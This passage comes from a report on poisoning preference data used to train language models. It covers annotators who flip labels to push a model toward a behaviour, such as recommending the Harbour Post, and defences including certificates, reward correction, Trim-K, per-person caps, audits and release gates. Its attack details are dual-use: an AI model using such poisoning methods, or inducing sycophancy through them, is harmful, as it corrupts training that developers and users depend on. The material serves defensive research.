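| The same, plus a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models as aids | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The description covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from a good answer. The same annotators worked under all three conditions but on different sets of pairs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so differences between the sets could explain the smallest gain, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large for that.

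A developer could provide all of this help without revealing which checkpoint wrote an answer or when the next one is due. But some of the help also contains hints about the model. An attacker who reads a new guideline to mark down flattery could guess, without counting anything, that the current model flatters too much. The developer can't withhold the guideline because annotators need it to do their job.

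### The dispute over secrecy

Developers and their contractors have commercial reasons for secrecy. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, employers protect their clients' trade secrets by assigning tasks without naming the client, the application or the purpose, and they warn workers not to discuss their work. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive. Big Tech should be held accountable* reports that job listings commonly omit the final client and identify projects only by a nickname or a brief description.

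One argument for telling workers more is that they cannot consent to a job they know nothing about. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" in 2024 and ended up moderating violent and sexual material generated by Gemini. She told The Guardian that nobody had warned her or asked her to sign a consent form.

Workers also feel responsible for the people who read the results. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another GlobalLogic rater, had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert. She imagined a newly diagnosed patient searching for the information she was editing. A worker who knows where an answer will appear can better justify asking for an expert to take over.

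Most of these demands concern the client, the purpose and the risks of the work, so a developer could meet them and still keep checkpoint names and update dates private. Meeting the demands would help attackers somewhat, because they could choose projects whose labels train a public model and avoid those that only measure one. It would not help them track the model from round to round.

Separating workers conflicts more directly with their interests, since it can also stop them from organising. Casilli's *New Report by AFP* reproduces reporting that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association wants a code of conduct that guarantees freedom of association.

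International labour law is moving in the same direction. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) reports that the International Labour Conference adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026) adds that the convention covers data labelling, and that freedom of association and collective bargaining apply however workers are classified. The convention also requires clear information on pay and deductions, but this information would not tell workers which model they are judging. In countries that ratify the convention, a developer who keeps labellers apart to prevent collusion may have to show that this doesn't also prevent them from organising.

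### Users and fixed rules

Withholding works least well against deployment users, because the developer has to let them use the model. They can repeat a question after every suspected update, and if the developer sells the same checkpoint through an API, a short program can collect 3,820 answers far faster than an annotator could read them. To hide an update from users as in the mixing example, the developer would have to answer three quarters of their requests with the old checkpoint, and most customers would not get the improvement they were paying for.

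The company can more easily hide whether a particular rating enters the training data. A user who sees the model change would then have even less reason to attribute the change to their own ratings.

Pair-dependent attacks also still work under most of these measures, because the *Harbour Post* card refers only to the prompt and the answers, which the developer has to show. Assigned prompts and caps reduce the damage, but they do so by limiting how many useful pairs the attacker receives.

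Mixing has a similar side effect. When both answers come from a checkpoint with a rate of 6%, about 11 pairs in 100 contain exactly one recommendation. In the mixture, where the rate is 3%, about 6 in 100 do, so the attacker has roughly half as many opportunities. This effect depends on the older checkpoint showing the behaviour less often, and it would reverse if the developer had already begun to train the behaviour away. A developer facing this kind of attacker needs ways to find false labels or training methods that tolerate them.

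## Defences that assume the attacker sees everything

Some training methods and labelling rules limit the damage from false labels without keeping anything secret. Their designers ask how much harm an attacker could do even with full knowledge of the model.

### The argument over relying on secrecy

Bose and colleagues place no limit on what their attacker knows. They argue that an attacker with enough background knowledge can infer a model's hidden parameters even from a prediction interface that returns only the model's outputs. A defence that limits the damage from an attacker who sees everything also limits the damage from anyone who sees less, so the developer doesn't have to guess what each annotator has noticed, whom they talk to or whether a confidential document has leaked.

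The argument against these defences is that they assume an attacker far more dangerous than any single annotator. An annotator reads a few hundred sampled answers a week and can need weeks to detect a change in one behaviour. Inferring billions of parameters from the same text would be much harder. A defence against the stronger attacker may discard honest labels or require many more of them, and the developer pays for the wasted or extra labels in every round, even if nobody is attacking.

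Bose and colleagues let the developer decide how much to pay. They choose a learner's settings by minimising

ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

where κ is the weight that the developer gives to attacks. Suppose one setting has an ordinary loss of 0.20 and a worst-case loss of 0.90, while another has losses of 0.25 and 0.50. The developer should choose the second only if κ is above 0.125. Someone who considers an all-seeing attacker unlikely can set κ low and keep most of the model's ordinary performance.

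### A limit on damage from any attacker

The worst-case loss in this formula is a certificate, a proven upper limit on what any attacker can achieve. Earlier certificates covered attackers who corrupt a dataset once, before training. Bose and colleagues extend the idea to attackers who watch the learner and respond, in four steps:

1. They describe the learner as a Markov process. At each step it takes its current parameters θ and one data point, and computes new parameters θ'. How it arrived at θ makes no difference.
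2. They give the attacker a fixed share of the data. With probability ε, the next data point comes from the attacker, who can choose any value within a permitted set. Otherwise it comes from honest people.
3. They treat the attack as a control problem. The attacker sees θ, chooses a false data point and receives a payoff ℓ(θ), such as the model's error. The goal is the highest average payoff over a long run.
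4. They choose a function λ that gives every possible θ a number. The attacker's average payoff can't exceed the largest value, over all parameters and permitted false data points, of

E[λ(θ')] + ℓ(θ) - λ(θ)

Here E is the expected value after the next step. The limit holds because the parameters eventually settle into a stable distribution, in which λ has the same average before and after each step. The two λ terms therefore cancel on average, leaving only the payoff, and an average can't exceed a maximum. This is an instance of weak duality. Any λ gives a valid limit, though a poorly chosen λ gives one too loose to be useful.

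The earlier averaging example, in which the attacker supplies 20% of the numbers and the honest mean is 0.2, shows how this works. Suppose the learner computes each new estimate as 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the next number, and let z again be the attacker's number, between -1 and 1. With λ(θ) = 10θ, the expression becomes

(9θ + 0.16 + 0.2z) + θ - 10θ = 0.16 + 0.2z

Its largest value is 0.36, at z = 1, so no attacker can keep the average estimate above the level that a constant 1 reaches. With λ(θ) = 0, the method would give a limit of 1, which is true but follows from the range of the numbers alone.

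In a control problem like the one in the third step, one of the best strategies depends only on the current parameters, so an attacker who can read them gains nothing from remembering earlier rounds. Annotators can't read the parameters, so they need a history to estimate the model's state from its answers.

The certificate assumes that honest data always comes from the same distribution. In a preference-collection loop, people judge answers that change with the policy, so a certificate for the whole loop would have to account for that change.

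### Noise, regularisation and the HelpSteer test

Bose and colleagues use their certificates to tune two defences. The first adds random noise to each update. They tuned the noise on 10 simulated datasets and tested it on 50 others, using learners that estimate an average of 20 numbers at once. They report that the tuned noise gave much lower error under attack than no defence. It is not obvious from the update rule why noise would help. The noise averages out to zero, so it doesn't weaken the average pull of a false number, and it adds some error of its own. Developers should want this result independently checked before using noise in a preference-collection loop.

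It is easier to see how regularisation works. At each step, the learner multiplies its parameters by

1 - ση

where η is the learning rate and σ the strength of regularisation. This keeps the parameters small and makes the effect of old data fade. At the strongest setting that Bose and colleagues tried (η = 0.005, σ = 0.06), a false label's direct contribution halves in about 2,300 steps. At the weakest (η = 0.00005, σ = 0.003), it takes about 4.6 million. Honest labels fade at the same rate, so strong regularisation also makes the model forget what it should have learned.

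In image classification tests, the attacker supplied between 1% and 5% of the data. Two simulated attacks used the model's current parameters to construct harmful examples, and a third flipped labels. All three did less damage than the certificate's upper bound, as they must if the proof is right. The gap could mean that the certificate is too pessimistic or that better attacks exist.

The experiment closest to preference training used HelpSteer, a dataset of scored answers that preceded HelpSteer3:

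1. Bose and colleagues passed each prompt and answer through BERT, an older language model, and kept the 30 directions in which its features varied most.
2. They rescaled people's scores for helpfulness and correctness from a range of 0 to 4 to a range of -1 to 1.
3. They trained a linear reward model to predict the scores, and compared different learning rates and strengths of regularisation.

Poorly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable according to both the certificate and the simulated attacks, while settings with lower certificates were more robust.

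The model was very small. BERT's features stayed fixed, so an attacker could influence only 31 weights, one for each direction plus a constant. People had scored single answers instead of choosing between two, and the researchers did not use the reward model to train a policy. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning from human feedback to future work. Their experiment shows that a developer can compute a certificate for a simple reward model, but not yet for a language model in training.

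### Correcting rewards for a known attack budget

In their 2025 paper on online RLHF, Yang and colleagues follow their attack with a defence. It assumes that the attacker can falsify at most C of the m comparisons between a behaviour and the baseline, and that the developer knows C. If the attacker could falsify every comparison, no defence would work.

The defence raises the behaviour's share of wins, w, before converting it into a reward:

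corrected share = w + C/(C + m) × (1 - w)

Suppose moving right in the grid experiment wins 65 of 100 comparisons, and the attacker turns 10 of those wins into losses. The observed share of wins is 55%, and the correction raises it to about 59%. The correction raises low shares the most, which encourages the agent to keep trying behaviours that the attacker may have made look bad.

The correction can't return a behaviour to first place once the attack has pushed it into second. If the attacker can falsify 20 comparisons, the observed share for moving right falls to 45%. The correction raises it to 54%, but also raises the honest share for moving down from 50% to 58%, so the order stays wrong. Protection has to come from collecting enough comparisons that the attacker can't reverse the order.

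Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy if m is large enough. One of their conditions is

m ≥ 32C√d / (αε₀)

Here d measures how complicated the reward function is, α is the smallest slope of the formula linking rewards to choices, and ε₀ is the required precision. With the simulation's values (605, 0.196 and 0.0025), the guarantee requires about 1.6 million comparisons in total for each one the attacker can falsify. It limits the number of false results but not how the attacker chooses them, so it also covers attackers who adapt.

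In the simulation, the defended agent chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million moves, as often as the undefended agent did without an attack. This was an easy test. The formulas in the paper imply about eight trillion comparisons for each behaviour, and the attacker falsified about five million of them, or six in every ten million. Such a small change would hardly affect a share of wins even without a correction. Because the undefended agent faced no attack, the comparison also doesn't show that the correction was necessary.

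Ni and Lai study a setting closer to ordinary labelling, in which each piece of behaviour receives one label and the learner can't remove a false label by repeating the query. Their attacker has a budget for the whole run instead of one for each comparison. The learner must still be given an upper limit on that budget.

### DPO when some labels are false

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues presented a defence for DPO against an attacker who flips up to K labels in a finished dataset. The developer knows K but not which labels are false. The method doesn't try to find them. Instead, it reduces the influence of the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels were false:

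1. It turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers and calculates the difference between the two lists in a pair.
2. It multiplies the size of this difference by β, a DPO setting, to obtain an impact score. The score measures how far a flipped label would shift the training gradient.
3. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

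Flipping a label reverses the direction of the difference without changing its size, so an attacker can't lower a pair's score by mislabelling it. With the main experiment's settings, Soft-Trim-K gives the highest-scoring pair 9% of its normal weight and a pair halfway to the cut-off about 30%.

Both methods also remove or weaken honest labels. The analysis therefore adds the error caused by the defence to the error from false labels that survive it. For Trim-K, the surviving attack can shift the average gradient by at most

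K × s / (N - K)

where N is the number of pairs and s is the highest score among those that remain.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped. They compared each resulting policy with one trained by ordinary DPO on honest labels. The table shows the KL divergence between the two policies' probabilities over sets of 100 candidate answers. Lower is better, and zero means the probabilities were identical. The high-impact attack flips the pairs with the highest scores, while the targeted attack tries to move the policy in the opposite direction from honest training.

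| Training method | No attack | Random flips | High-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
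| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well against the high-impact attack because it removed exactly the pairs the attacker had flipped. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the false labels, also discarded many honest ones, and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Regularisation, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, helped more in that case.

Noise-corrected DPO, which assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, was the best method in the table against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. A developer who treats dishonest labels as random noise could therefore make an attack more damaging. WDPO, which other researchers designed for changes in the data distribution, was the most stable and had the lowest figure under the targeted attack. Its result was almost as far from that of ordinary DPO when there was no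 attack.

These results give some support to the objection that the defences can do harm. Yang and colleagues call the 30% budget a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. If Anthropic's 20 most prolific contractors had shared their work equally, about eight would have had to lie on every label to reach it. In tests on three datasets, the regularised defences did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but at smaller budgets the defence could do more harm than the attack. The zero differences for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K without an attack also depend on the developer knowing that K is zero. When the developer wrongly expected 48,000 false labels in clean data, the differences rose to 0.018 and 0.007. This is less than the damage from flipping 30% of labels at random, but the defences brought no benefit in return.

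The guarantee covers any fixed set of up to K flips, even if the attacker knows the defence. For a single round of training on a finished batch, it therefore holds whether the attacker chose the flips from a card or after studying earlier checkpoints. But it doesn't extend to several rounds, because an attack in one round changes the answers people judge in the next, and the small errors the guarantee allows could accumulate. The proof also applies only to log-linear policies, which learn one weight for each feature. Yang and colleagues ran preliminary tests on small policies of a more complex kind, but did not establish the guarantee for them.

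### Capping influence

Developers can also limit influence without changing the training method. A useful result for this comes from the study of attacks on offline DPO, in which Yang and colleagues calculate the minimum number of flips needed to make a log-linear policy match the attacker's target:

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

Here ‖g†‖ is the size of the gradient that honest training would have at the target. If it is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips, whatever they know. With a cap of 100 labels per person, the attack would take at least five people, and possibly more, because the formula gives only a minimum. An attacker who wants a smaller change may need fewer flips, and the developer can't calculate a separate minimum for every possible target.

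Collecting several labels per pair reduces the share of outcomes that attackers decide. Suppose that 5% of annotators are dishonest, the system assigns pairs at random, and honest annotators always agree. Attackers then decide 5% of outcomes with one label per pair, but only about 0.7% with a majority vote among three annotators, which triples the labelling cost.

But honest annotators often disagree, and a single dishonest vote then decides the result. If each of two honest annotators has a 73% chance of preferring the better answer, they will split on about 39% of pairs. If neither cares whether an answer mentions the *Harbour Post*, they will split on half of the pairs that differ only in that way. Extra labels therefore protect clear comparisons much better than close ones.

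Besides capping tasks, a developer can limit the share of the training data that comes from any one person. If nobody may supply more than 1% of the dataset, the developer needs at least 100 contributors. The limit works whether the attacker has the model's weights or has never seen an earlier checkpoint. Because one person may control several accounts, identity checks may matter more than the exact size of the limit.

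In a random audit, trusted reviewers judge some pairs again after annotators have submitted their labels. If the developer chooses the pairs only at that point, nobody can know in advance which ones to label honestly. Repeated gold questions don't offer this protection. If reviewers check 2% of labels, they have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one of an attacker's 350 false labels, but only a 15% chance if the attacker submits eight.

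A pattern of false labels is stronger evidence than a single one, which proves little. If an annotator judged eight otherwise equal pairs and chose the *Harbour Post* every time, random choice would produce that result only about 0.4% of the time. But a reviewer who searched thousands of names for such patterns would also find some that arose by chance.

A release gate can catch an attack that has already affected the policy if the developer tests each checkpoint on questions that were not part of its training. The developer can generate thousands of answers quickly, so a rise from 2% to 6% in recommendations of the *Harbour Post* would be easy to detect if the tests included questions about newspapers.

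Knowing what to test is difficult. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a model came to accept an invented animal as real while its general knowledge score hardly changed. OpenAI's tests also did not stop the sycophancy update. A gate that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a slow attack, so the developer should also compare each checkpoint with a much older version.

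Of these four measures, the attack experiments by Bose and colleagues and Yang and colleagues included only repeated comparisons, in the grid simulation where the attacker could falsify few results. They therefore provide no estimate of how much limits per person, random audits or release gates would each reduce a real attack.
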